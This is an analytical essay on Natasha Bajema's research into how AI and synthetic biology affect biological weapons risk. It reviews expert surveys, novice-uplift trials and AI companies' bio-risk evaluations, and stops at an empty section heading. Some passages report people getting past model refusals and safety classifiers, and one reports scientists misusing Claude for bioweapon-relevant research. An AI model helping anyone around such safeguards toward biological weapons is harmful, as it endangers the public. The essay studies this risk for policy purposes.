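# Natasha Bajema on AI, synthetic biology and the risk of biological weapons

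## Bajema's work and the ideas behind her analysis

Natasha E. Bajema studies how new technologies change the risk from weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a term that covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. She works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. In some of her writing, she examines how far computing has made it easier to build biological weapons, which use disease-causing organisms or toxins to do harm. The two fields most relevant to that question are synthetic biology, in which scientists apply engineering methods to living systems, and artificial intelligence (AI). She gave her fullest answer in January 2026 in *Revolution or Evolution?*, written with Zarka. They drew on a one-year technical study and judged AI's effect on WMD so far "evolutionary". The ideas behind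 that judgment go back to papers she wrote in 2018 and 2024.

Bajema holds a doctorate in international relations from the Fletcher School at Tufts University and, by CNS's account, has spent more than a decade working on nuclear policy and emerging technology within the US government. In October 2008 she joined the WMD Center, the National Defense University's research centre on WMD. Between 2010 and 2013 she was on loan to the Pentagon's office for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes and to the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency of the Department of Energy. At the university she led Emergence and Convergence, a multi-year study of what new technologies mean for countering WMD, funded by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The study's 2018 papers covered biotechnology, 3D printing and AI, among other fields. She later directed the Converging Risks Lab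 at the Council on Strategic Risks in Washington before moving to CNS, where she also co-edits the *Nonproliferation Review*. Her background is in policy, and her 2018 and 2024 papers draw together other people's technical work and contain no experiments of her own.

### Terms

Bajema and Zarka describe weapon development as a pathway with five stages. In research and development, a programme works out what to make and how. Acquisition means obtaining the materials, equipment and people. Production means making enough of the material, weaponisation means turning it into a working weapon, and delivery means getting it to a target. The division matters because a weapon requires all five stages, and a tool that shortens one may not help with the next.

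AI could help along this pathway in two ways. It could provide uplift, which means helping less skilled people do what they otherwise could not, as when a novice completes a routine calculation with a chatbot's help. It could also raise the ceiling, which means extending what already skilled or well-resourced actors can do, as when an experienced laboratory uses a specialised model to attempt a protein design previously out of its reach. Both terms describe ability, not intent, which is an actor's decision to pursue or use a weapon. Most of the relevant tools are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Because direct data on weapons programmes are scarce, researchers in this field often rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments.

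### From organisms to data

A recurring idea in Bajema's work on biology is that software can act on living things once scientists have turned them into data. Her circle called this the "digitization of biology". In *Biodata Risks and Synthetic Biology*, DiEuliis, Lutes and Giordano (2018) used the phrase for the build-up of genetic code and related information, such as the proteins that genes encode and what those proteins do, with the aim of engineering biology for specific purposes. Three months later, in *The Digitization of Biology*, Bajema, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) examined the trend's implications and sought to identify new risks and challenges for governance.

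*WMD in the Digital Age* (Bajema, 2018) explains the mechanism in more detail and cites the joint paper for much of it. Sequencing machines read an organism's DNA and convert it into a file. Scientists deposit these files in online databases, where others can search and analyse them without handling a physical sample. DNA synthesis reverses the process by turning a file into a molecule. Her clearest example is from 2010, when the geneticist J. Craig Venter's team assembled a genome from digitised sequences, synthesised the DNA and placed it in a bacterial cell, which began to grow and replicate. Laboratory work is changing in a similar way, since automated machines can run programmed protocols for experiments that people once performed by hand. Bajema concluded that biotechnology was becoming a branch of information technology.

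Security officials have more difficulty controlling digital files than physical samples because people can copy files easily and send them across borders instantly, and the owner cannot easily recall them. Bajema expected this to speed the spread of weapons-relevant knowledge and leave investigators with fewer physical traces to follow. Intruders could also break into a company's network and steal its genomic data, or tamper with the data and halt its research. Bajema reported growing concern about China's purchases of sequencing companies and wrote that a weapons programme could use large collections of human genomic data. She did not explain how, so this remains a suspicion.

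Digitisation was one of three trends in that paper. The second, convergence, is the merging of once separate disciplines. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, combined computing with genetics and helped to launch bioinformatics. The third, democratisation, is the spread of capabilities from governments and large firms to small groups and individuals. Bajema pointed to hobbyist biology. About 25 people came to the first meeting of the DIYbio group, in a pub near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2008, and two years later its message board had more than 2,000 subscribers. By 2017 more than 300 student teams were entering iGEM, an annual competition to design and build biological systems. Bajema called for new forms of governance because treaties and export controls, which governments designed to restrain states and manufacturers, are poorly suited to restraining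 small groups and individuals.

Those figures show that many more people had taken up basic genetic engineering, but not that any of them could make a weapon. Bajema herself acknowledged that there were "currently few direct links between emerging technologies and WMD".

### Tacit knowledge

Much of that distance consists of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill and judgment that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, a written method for measuring a thick sugar solution with a laboratory pipette gives the volume and the order of the steps, but not how slowly to release the plunger or how to spot the air bubble that will spoil the measurement. A student usually learns both from a practised colleague or by getting it wrong several times. Bajema took her account of the concept from Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, who added that such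 knowledge decays without regular practice. She also quoted Venter on his synthetic bacterium. Although his team was highly skilled, its new methods worked "only through a lengthy process of trial and error".

In 2018, Bajema was interested in how machines and files had begun to absorb some of this skill. She called the result embedded expertise. An engineer who perfects a design file for a 3D printer has done most of the work for everyone who later prints the part. Programmed laboratory machines carry the skill of the people who wrote their protocols, and video preserves some of what written descriptions leave out. By 2018, the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* had published more than 8,000 films of laboratory work. Suppliers in biology had also begun to offer standard genetic parts and ready-made gene-editing kits. This reduction in the expertise a task requires is generally called de-skilling.

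Bajema qualified this argument. Again following Tucker, she noted that many standard parts behave differently in different cell types or laboratories, and that gene editing can have unintended effects that only an experienced researcher could correct. De-skilling was also uneven. Reading and writing DNA had become much cheaper and easier, but getting synthetic DNA to function in a living cell, and then growing the organism in quantity, remained very challenging.

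This caution fits poorly with the paper's opening. Bajema began with an invented news report of a terrorist attack using a home-made biological weapon, and wrote that the potential for such an incident "already exists today". But a group of amateurs could carry out that attack only by completing the steps that she later described as demanding significant expertise. The later passage deserves more weight because it identifies where an unskilled group would probably fail. The opening is better read as an illustration of where the trends might lead.

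The paper also argues that officials cannot tell from someone's gene-editing tools whether that person intends to make a weapon. Weapons-usable nuclear material and dangerous pathogens have few legitimate uses, so an unauthorised holder invites suspicion. Gene-editing tools have many, including in biofuels, food and medicine, and the technique that could make a pathogen more dangerous could also stop a mosquito from carrying the Zika virus. For such tools, Bajema wrote, "there is no way to discern intent from capability", and intent may therefore matter more. In 2018 her argument was about detection, and the paper largely leaves open whether many people with the tools would want a weapon.

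### The 2024 primer on generative AI

AI had a small place in the 2018 paper, as the coming way to find patterns in the data that digitisation had produced. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed the discussion. CNS (2023) reported that Bajema and her colleague Allison Berke were examining whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help states or other groups make biological weapons and so reduce the need for tacit knowledge. They were separately studying specialist tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. According to the same article, the excitement about AI had yet to produce significant empirical research.

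*Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), published in December 2024, explains the technology to diplomats and policymakers. Bajema built the guide on a distinction between predictive and generative AI. She uses "predictive AI" for specialised models that developers train on curated data to forecast, classify or optimise within one task. Her example is a model that learns from labelled photographs to judge, with 90 per cent likelihood, whether a picture contains a cat. Such a model can outperform people at its task but is useless for any other, and if the question changes, its developers must start again with new data. Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, code or designs resembling their training data. Their output is partly random, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. Bajema conceded that both kinds technically make predictions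 and offered the distinction as an aid to thinking about uses.

Large language models are a type of generative AI. Developers first train them to predict the next words in enormous quantities of text, then refine them on labelled examples, and finally adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Bajema calls the result a foundation model or frontier model, though "frontier model" usually refers only to general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities of their time.

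Training data limit both predictive and generative models. A predictive model needs data that closely match the question, and an average algorithm with good data can outperform a better one with poor data. Bajema warned that relevant and representative datasets do not exist for many WMD problems. A generative model has far more material to draw on, but most of it comes from the internet and has little bearing on specialised security problems. Where the data have gaps, the model may hallucinate, producing a plausible falsehood. She was warning officials who hoped to use AI against proliferation, but the same limits apply to anyone trying to build a weapon. They also fit the pattern she had described in 2018. Genome data are plentiful and software can do a great deal with them, but much laboratory skill has never been recorded in a form from which a model could learn.

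Bajema recalled that before 2022 many in her field assumed a digital technology would barely affect the physical work of a weapons programme. She thought this was mistaken, because computers and weapons programmes had developed together since the 1950s. After ChatGPT, opinion swung the other way, and she thought "too much emphasis" was now placed on the risks of foundation models. But she added that generative AI is cheap and accessible and may lower the barriers to useful WMD-related knowledge. The guide's introduction also describes a "closing window" in which to steer the technology towards good outcomes.

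Her chapter on flaws and risks gives three reasons for thinking the early alarm "overblown". First, developers had trained most models to refuse harmful requests, although she acknowledged that experts had already found ways around the refusals. Second, models hallucinated, so a malicious user could not rely on an answer without consulting a specialist, which removed much of the benefit. Third, information alone does not supply tacit knowledge. The first two reasons are less durable because they depend on the state of the software, and Bajema noted that error rates had fallen over several generations of models. The third concerns the work itself, but she expected that even this barrier might weaken as models improved. She supported none of the three with a measurement of what people could do with a model's help.

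Her description of the technology is now out of date. Most models at the time lacked direct access to the internet and had too little memory for long tasks. The software that let them act as agents, carrying out a series of steps on their own, usually required some programming skill. Her assessment relied partly on these shortcomings, and to that extent it aged quickly.

Bajema expected predictive tools to have the most immediate effects, which helps explain her complaint about emphasis. She thought these effects would come in the stages of the pathway richest in data and automation: research and development, production, and delivery. They would differ greatly between nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Generative models "may someday" affect every stage. She was also concerned about tools that combine predictive and generative approaches, such as AlphaFold 3, a later version of the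 protein model. Such tools seem more likely to extend what trained scientists can do than to help beginners, so people who focus on chatbots could overlook them. She wanted governments to establish a baseline of what current models could contribute to WMD development and repeat the evaluation with each new version, to find out whether either effect was growing.

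## What her expert survey found about AI and biological weapons

In the 2024 guide, Bajema reasoned from how AI models work. For *Revolution or Evolution?*, she and Zarka instead spent a year collecting specialists' views on how AI might affect WMD over the next five to ten years. They relied on specialists because they considered much of the existing literature speculative and could find few historical cases to analyse. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works to counter WMD, paid for the study. Bajema and Zarka published the paper on 29 January 2026 through the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Zarka works, although the title page is dated September 2025.

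### How the study worked

The team first identified the main areas of concern through a literature review and preliminary interviews. It then ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, covering every stage of the development pathway, along with operational planning and disinformation. Respondents answered some questions on a scale and others in writing. They saw only the sections that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip any question outside their field. The results ran to more than 200 pages. Finally, experts from government, universities and industry met for a workshop, where they discussed the findings, used forecasting techniques to imagine plausible near-term scenarios, and tried to separate visible trends from the forces driving them.

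Between 29 and 53 people answered each core question on biological weapons, compared with 20 to 42 for nuclear weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and their backgrounds ranged from the biosciences and nuclear engineering to non-proliferation policy and AI. The team gave priority to specialists who advise or support government decision-makers.

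Bajema and Zarka started from the assumption that AI can directly affect a piece of weapons work only if people have turned it into data or if computers and machines can automate it. They also allowed for indirect effects through technologies such as gene synthesis and 3D printing, which turn digital designs into physical objects. The assumption extends Bajema's earlier idea of the digitisation of biology. It also suggests that AI will help most with design and least with work that has left few records, which is roughly the pattern the experts described. Because the analysis was built around this assumption, the experts' agreement supports it less strongly than an independent finding would.

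### Expectations at each stage

Experts expected AI to be most useful in research and development. A majority agreed that predictive AI could use genetic sequence data to help select or modify pathogens, provided the data were high-quality and well annotated. Bajema and Zarka add that AI can search the scientific literature and propose new proteins, which may reduce the expertise needed to get started. The remaining barrier is experimental work, and Bajema and Zarka caution that "design" is not "capability". Many respondents described biology as "messy". For instance, a model may predict how a protein will fold, but finding out whether living cells will make it in useful amounts takes laboratory work and experience.

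The same part of the survey covered Bajema's 2018 suspicion about human genomic data. Most respondents agreed that AI can identify genetic markers associated with particular populations. But they noted that markers unique to one ethnic group are rare, and considered precise targeting scientifically problematic.

Respondents expected AI to help with acquisition mainly by providing information. It could help a less experienced group understand what materials and equipment a project requires. The group would still face controls on dangerous materials and screening by suppliers, and would need the skill to use any materials it obtained. Respondents saw benchtop DNA synthesis, which uses machines small enough for an ordinary laboratory, as an emerging risk, though many pointed out that making DNA is only one step in a complex process.

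In production, respondents expected AI and automation to take over routine laboratory tasks and to improve the running of bioreactors, the vessels in which organisms grow. They thought well-resourced actors would benefit most. Production is difficult because living material varies from batch to batch and dangerous organisms require strict containment, and both are harder to manage in larger quantities.

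Bajema and Zarka see the smallest role for AI in weaponisation. An organism has to remain alive and effective outside the laboratory, and in their view AI does not solve that problem, partly because weaponisation has few legitimate uses and so there is little data to train a model on. AI could help more with delivery, which involves planning and forecasting, because good civilian tools for these tasks already exist. Respondents thought the value of this help would depend on the data and on the ability to adapt as conditions changed. The behaviour of a living agent in the open also remains hard to predict.

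The experts agreed most strongly about disinformation, which falls outside the five stages. Bajema and Zarka report an "overwhelming consensus" that generative AI could produce disinformation that would complicate the public health response to an attack, increase its psychological impact and raise the number of casualties. They rank disinformation and planning support as the most mature and immediate risks across all three weapon types. But someone can cause alarm with a false report of an outbreak without having a laboratory or a weapon, so this agreement is poor evidence on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

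Like Bajema's survey, an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the usefulness of general-purpose AI varies across the stages of weapons development, though it described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested".

### Who gains most

Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up the work of people who already have much of the necessary skill but does much less to bring beginners up to their level.

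The paper identifies different main beneficiaries in different places. In the main text, the experts interviewed point to states with strong technical expertise and resources, which can build their own models and train them on proprietary or classified data. The survey summary refers more broadly to well-resourced actors and those with "baseline expertise". The table of trends lists state programmes working on novel designs and also "mid-level" actors, meaning scientists who lack knowledge of weaponisation.

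These descriptions are compatible if AI does different things for different groups. A state programme already has most of the skills it needs, so AI mainly extends what it can attempt. A trained scientist outside such a programme can run experiments and recognise a bad answer, but may know little about neighbouring fields, and AI could fill some of those gaps. A novice cannot spot AI's errors or act reliably on its correct answers. Many of the interviewed experts said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot act on the answers.

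The claim about mid-level scientists is the least well explained. These scientists lack knowledge of weaponisation, the area where Bajema and Zarka expect AI to contribute least. AI might help them with earlier stages, or with any written knowledge about later ones, but Bajema and Zarka do not specify which gap it would close. They also call this benefit "uplift", although their definition links that term to less skilled people. A reader who looked only at the table could therefore mistake a finding about trained scientists for one about amateurs.

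Some later events fit the emphasis on trained users. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. Kaelber (2026) noted in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the users had hidden their countries. But these are only the cases that one company detected and chose to publish. They cannot show how often novices make similar attempts, or how much Claude helped in any of the five cases.

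### Inconsistencies in the paper

The paper contains conflicting statements about production. In the survey summary, Bajema and Zarka report that respondents saw AI and automation as major "uplifts" for scaling up production. In the table of trends, they write that AI has "limited impact on production scale-up and weaponisation". The difference may come partly from the sources, since the summary is based on questionnaire answers and the table on group discussion. The two statements may also describe different situations. Automated equipment could make a large, well-funded facility more efficient, while AI software alone would do little for a group without one. That reading fits the summary's comment that well-resourced actors would benefit most, but Bajema and Zarka do not offer it, and nobody outside the team can check it without the underlying answers.

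A second conflict concerns less skilled groups. In the appendix, Bajema and Zarka write that AI may shorten timelines and lower technical barriers "across the entire biological weapons pathway". In the main text, they report that most of the experts they interviewed thought AI "does not fundamentally transform the risk landscape for less-skilled groups". Both statements can be true, and a model by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, helps to show why. They treat a biological attack as a chain of six stages, which largely overlap with Bajema and Zarka's five. To find the chance of completing the whole chain, they multiply the chances of success at each stage, each calculated on the assumption that all earlier stages have succeeded:

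P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of getting through research and a 1 per cent chance of getting through weaponisation, and would face no difficulty elsewhere. Its overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.9 per cent. Lowering the research barrier almost doubles the group's chance of success, but the group would still fail more than 99 times in 100. Whether that change matters depends on how many groups try and how much harm a success would cause. Bajema and Zarka give no figures for either, so it is unclear how large a change their phrase "fundamentally transform" requires.

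Anterola and colleagues also point out that acquisition and delivery can each succeed by more than one route. The chance of getting through either stage is at least as high as the chance by any one route, so an analyst who judges a stage difficult after considering only one route will underestimate the risk.

The paper's statements on weaponisation are harder to reconcile. In the main text, Bajema and Zarka write that AI does not solve the problem of keeping organisms alive and effective. In the appendix, they write that it is "potentially solving technical challenges" in scaling up biological agents and improving their stability. Most likely, the appendix lists conceivable uses, while the main text gives the team's view of which ones are practical. Bajema and Zarka call the uses in the appendix "potential" and say they all depend on good data, which they consider scarce for weaponisation.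 The main text is therefore the better guide to their view. The appendix also shows signs of hasty editing, which is another reason not to rely much on a single phrase from it. Its tables repeat blocks of entries under different headings, and the chemical weapons table includes the acquisition and production rows twice.

### What the experts' judgments can support

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a 2010 methods paper, described formal expert elicitation as one of the few ways to bring scientific knowledge together when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, but acknowledged criticism of the method's validity. Analysts of sophisticated biological attacks have almost no modern record of successful attacks against which to check their estimates. Analysts of cyberattacks, by contrast, can use records of real breaches, as Anterola and colleagues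 note. Experts can improve estimates of biological attacks by discussing their reasons and stating their uncertainty, but they cannot verify those estimates against past cases.

Bajema and Zarka's study therefore shows what informed people believed and why, but not what anyone could do with AI's help. Measuring that requires experiments like those other researchers have run with AI models. The study also does not show precisely how widely the experts shared each belief, because Bajema and Zarka use terms such as "most", "a majority" and "overwhelming consensus" without publishing the distribution of answers. The reader cannot tell whether "a majority" means 15 of 29 respondents or nearly all of 53. Bajema and Zarka also do not report the total number of respondents or the response rate.

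A smaller study is an example of fuller reporting. For *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) contacted 25 biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, of whom 13 took part. Like Bajema and Zarka, they combined a literature review, interviews, surveys and workshops, but they ran the survey twice and defined consensus as at least 80 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions and 75 per cent on questions with a scale. They had separate categories for weaker agreement and for dissent. Readers can therefore see that the panel agreed that regulation would fail to keep pace with synthetic biology but disagreed about how to raise awareness of the risks. Thirteen people are a small sample, though, and Bajema and Zarka consulted a considerably larger group.

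The choice of experts matters as much as their number. People who advise governments may know more than outsiders about past weapons programmes and current threats, but they may also read the same assessments and share the same assumptions, which would make their agreement less informative than it appears. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a 2012 elicitation on two flame retardants, concluded that the mix of experts had almost certainly affected the outcome, and that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents suggest. Participants complained that they could not answer "I don't know". Bajema and Zarka avoided this problem by letting people skip questions, although this meant that a different group answered each one.

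Experts can also misjudge how quickly AI will improve. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concluded from this that specialists "consistently underestimate" AI progress in their own fields, but one missed forecast is weak evidence of a consistent pattern.

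That error concerned the speed of software, and some of the judgments in Bajema and Zarka's study could be wrong in the same way. Others concern how hard it is to grow organisms and keep them stable, which biologists know from direct experience. Those judgments could become obsolete if machines took over the physical work, which Bajema and Zarka accept might happen one day, but better chatbots alone would not make them so. They say that in the next five to ten years AI could move from improving existing processes to enabling new capabilities. Anterola and colleagues put more stress on the change already under way. They judge that the barriers posed by physical work and tacit knowledge still hold but are weakening, and that anyone who relies on these barriers must keep checking them.

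The experts answered before the models of 2026 existed, and laboratory work has also advanced since then. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reported that by September 2026 scientists had shown that AI can be used to produce novel viruses. Bajema and Zarka's table of trends had listed the laboratory validation of AI designs as a major hurdle. Trained scientists overcame that hurdle for these viruses, so the judgment now looks too cautious about what skilled teams can do. The result does not test what the experts believed about novices.

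## How she weighs claims of uplift, and what tests of AI models show

The experts' doubts about novices belong to a wider argument in *Revolution or Evolution?*. Bajema and Zarka think that much of the writing on AI and biological weapons considers only what people could do with the technology. They also ask why anyone would choose AI for this purpose, and how often people who could make such a weapon want one. Their argument has five premises:

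1. AI helps a weapons programme only if it solves a problem the programme has.
2. Established methods, or conventional weapons, may serve the same purpose better.
3. Most past attackers kept to methods they already knew.
4. The ability to make WMD and the intent to do so have rarely come together.
5. Making a weapon is still physical work that requires tacit knowledge.

They conclude that AI has not removed the main barriers to WMD. They also report that the interviewed experts widely believe AI does not change most actors' decisions about whether to pursue a biological weapon.

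The premise about familiar methods comes from those experts, who complained that risk analysts expect more novelty from attackers than history supports. Bajema and Zarka make the point about intent themselves, observing that information useful for causing biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have moved from interest to action. This is their best historical evidence, because it suggests that something other than a lack of information held most groups back. The record on governments is much weaker because, as they acknowledge, state programmes are almost always secret.

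Their treatment of intent has a gap. They say that comparison with conventional weapons, which are easier to acquire, use and control, limits would-be attackers' intent to pursue WMD. But if intent depends partly on difficulty, a tool that made biological weapons easier to build could also make more people want them. The rarity of such intent in the past would then be a less reliable guide to the future.

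### Costs and benefits for different actors

Bajema and Zarka assume that anyone considering AI would weigh its benefits and drawbacks "like any rational actor". Such an actor would ask whether traditional methods had already solved the problem and, if not, whether AI would improve novelty, speed, secrecy or effectiveness enough to justify the effort. They would also ask what expertise AI would require, what new risks it would bring, and whether public models give reliable answers. Bajema and Zarka pose these questions in general terms, and the answers differ greatly from one actor to another.

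A novice can rarely check or act on a model's answers, so the likely benefit is small, but a chatbot is free or cheap. The demand for a return on investment would stop a novice from building a specialised model, but not from asking a public one for help. A lack of skill, equipment and materials holds novices back, so for this group the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about physical work.

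AI is more worth using for a trained scientist, because its help with neighbouring fields has few drawbacks and a scientist can apply it. The main drawback is probably the risk of being discovered.

A state has the resources for specialised models, but it may also have methods that already work, in which case AI adds little. Bajema and Zarka add that the AI and biology specialists needed rarely work in the same institution, and that bureaucracy can slow or derail attempts to bring them together. How much AI helps also depends on the state's aims. They describe a shift in state interest from battlefield use of biological weapons towards covert or deniable operations. A government planning such operations might value novelty and secrecy more than one seeking a large arsenal.

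### Attention to nuclear and chemical risks

Bajema and Zarka contend that by neglecting intent, the literature exaggerates the danger from AI and biology and draws attention away from nuclear and chemical weapons. Their main example is nuclear command and control. Several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI in early warning and targeting systems, where an error could worsen a crisis. These governments have the weapons and have chosen to use AI, whereas an AI-assisted biological attack by a novice remains hypothetical.

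The example shows that the nuclear risk deserves attention, but it does not show that work on biology has displaced work on nuclear risk. That claim would need evidence about budgets, staff or publications, and they offer none. The comparison also mixes two kinds of risk, since AI in early warning affects how existing arsenals might be used but does not help anyone new acquire a weapon. They stress that they want balance and do not mean to play down biological risks.

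### From rare intent to low risk

Rare intent does not by itself make the risk low. If willingness and ability are independent of each other, the expected number of people who have both is

E = N × q

where N is the number of people able to make a weapon and q is the share of people who would want to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million has the intent. If 10,000 people are capable, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01. If AI widened the capable pool to 1,000,000, that number would rise to 1. The chance that at least one such person exists would go from about 1 per cent to about 63 per cent, although intent had not become any more common.

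The rarity of intent keeps the initial risk low but doesn't affect the proportion by which it grows. If the number of capable people rises a hundredfold, so does the expected number who are both capable and willing, whether the willing share is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The conclusion that AI has changed little therefore also depends on AI not greatly increasing the number of capable people. Bajema and Zarka argue that tacit knowledge is important, which is a reason to believe that AI doesn't, but they don't measure the increase.

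Treating ability and intent as independent is a simplification, because some people acquire skills in order to use them and a government can recruit scientists for a weapons programme. Anthropic disclosed cases of Claude misuse in September 2026, and Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) described the users as scientists and state-backed research groups, people who already had ability. Their intent is less certain, because the company said only that the misuse "could have supported" biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

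### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct test of whether AI widens the pool is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and arranged for them to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks without instruction. Together the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

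Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of the process, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The models seemed to help more with partial progress. Participants who had them did better on four of the five tasks. The largest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore slightly hinder people or more than double their success rate.

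If the number of capable people in the illustration grew in the same proportion, from 10,000 to 14,000, the expected number of people both willing and able would rise from 0.01 to 0.014. At the top of the interval, it would reach about 0.026. Success at a practice task is a crude measure of the ability to make a weapon, but these increases are far smaller than the hundredfold increase.

The trial supports Bajema and Zarka only moderately. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the study had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to combine the steps in a single project, so the trial left out barriers that a real group would face. On the other hand, models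 have improved since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

Their evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn manual skills better from demonstration than from text. Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. But more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So at least some tacit knowledge is easier to pick up alone than specialists assume.

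### Novices at the computer

Tests done entirely on computers have given very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training but little experience of complex biology, did programming tasks either with the models or with only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as "4.16×" more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

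One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. A typical question describes an experiment and asks the person to identify all the true statements in a list. Novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with language models, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

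Models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study were getting less from their models than they could have. More practised users might close some of that gap. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent on the virology test, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety tests.

The models gave no clear advantage on one task, a virology design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4 per cent, against 58.2 per cent for those without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which would mean that the models usually helped largely by finding the right source. They also acknowledge accidentally leaving out part of the instructions. On other tasks, the models seemed to help by correcting major errors, which a static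 archive of papers cannot do. If that finding holds, the slow spread of information over the past thirty years is an imperfect precedent for AI.

The study also offers evidence on how well safeguards protect against novices. Bajema and Zarka count the restrictions on public models as another obstacle for a weapons maker, but 89.6 per cent of the study's participants who had access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

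### What the AI companies have found

AI companies publish the results of their own tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could help a well-resourced group make new ones, for instance by substituting for very rare experts.

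In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors, which is consistent with Bajema and Zarka's view that skilled and well-funded groups gain most.

In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, although it could not replace rare experts. This is harder to reconcile with Bajema and Zarka's paper, which reported that AI does not fundamentally change the risk from less skilled groups. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, because a person with basic training is not a complete novice. But Anthropic sets the level of skill needed to get significant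 help from AI lower than the paper does.

A company may also assign a model to a risk category as a precaution. When OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry in 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give the kind of help that defines the category. Such a classification means the developer is unwilling to rule out that capability, which is weaker evidence than showing that people succeeded with the model's help.

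Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 with skilled users. Teams had 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

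Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that the company had not said what result would have counted as crossing it, and doubted that its method would give warning of a sudden jump. The results fit Bajema and Zarka's distinction between design and capability fairly well, because AI saved trained people weeks of work on a plan, but the plans were still poor guides to what would work.

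### Two readings of the evidence

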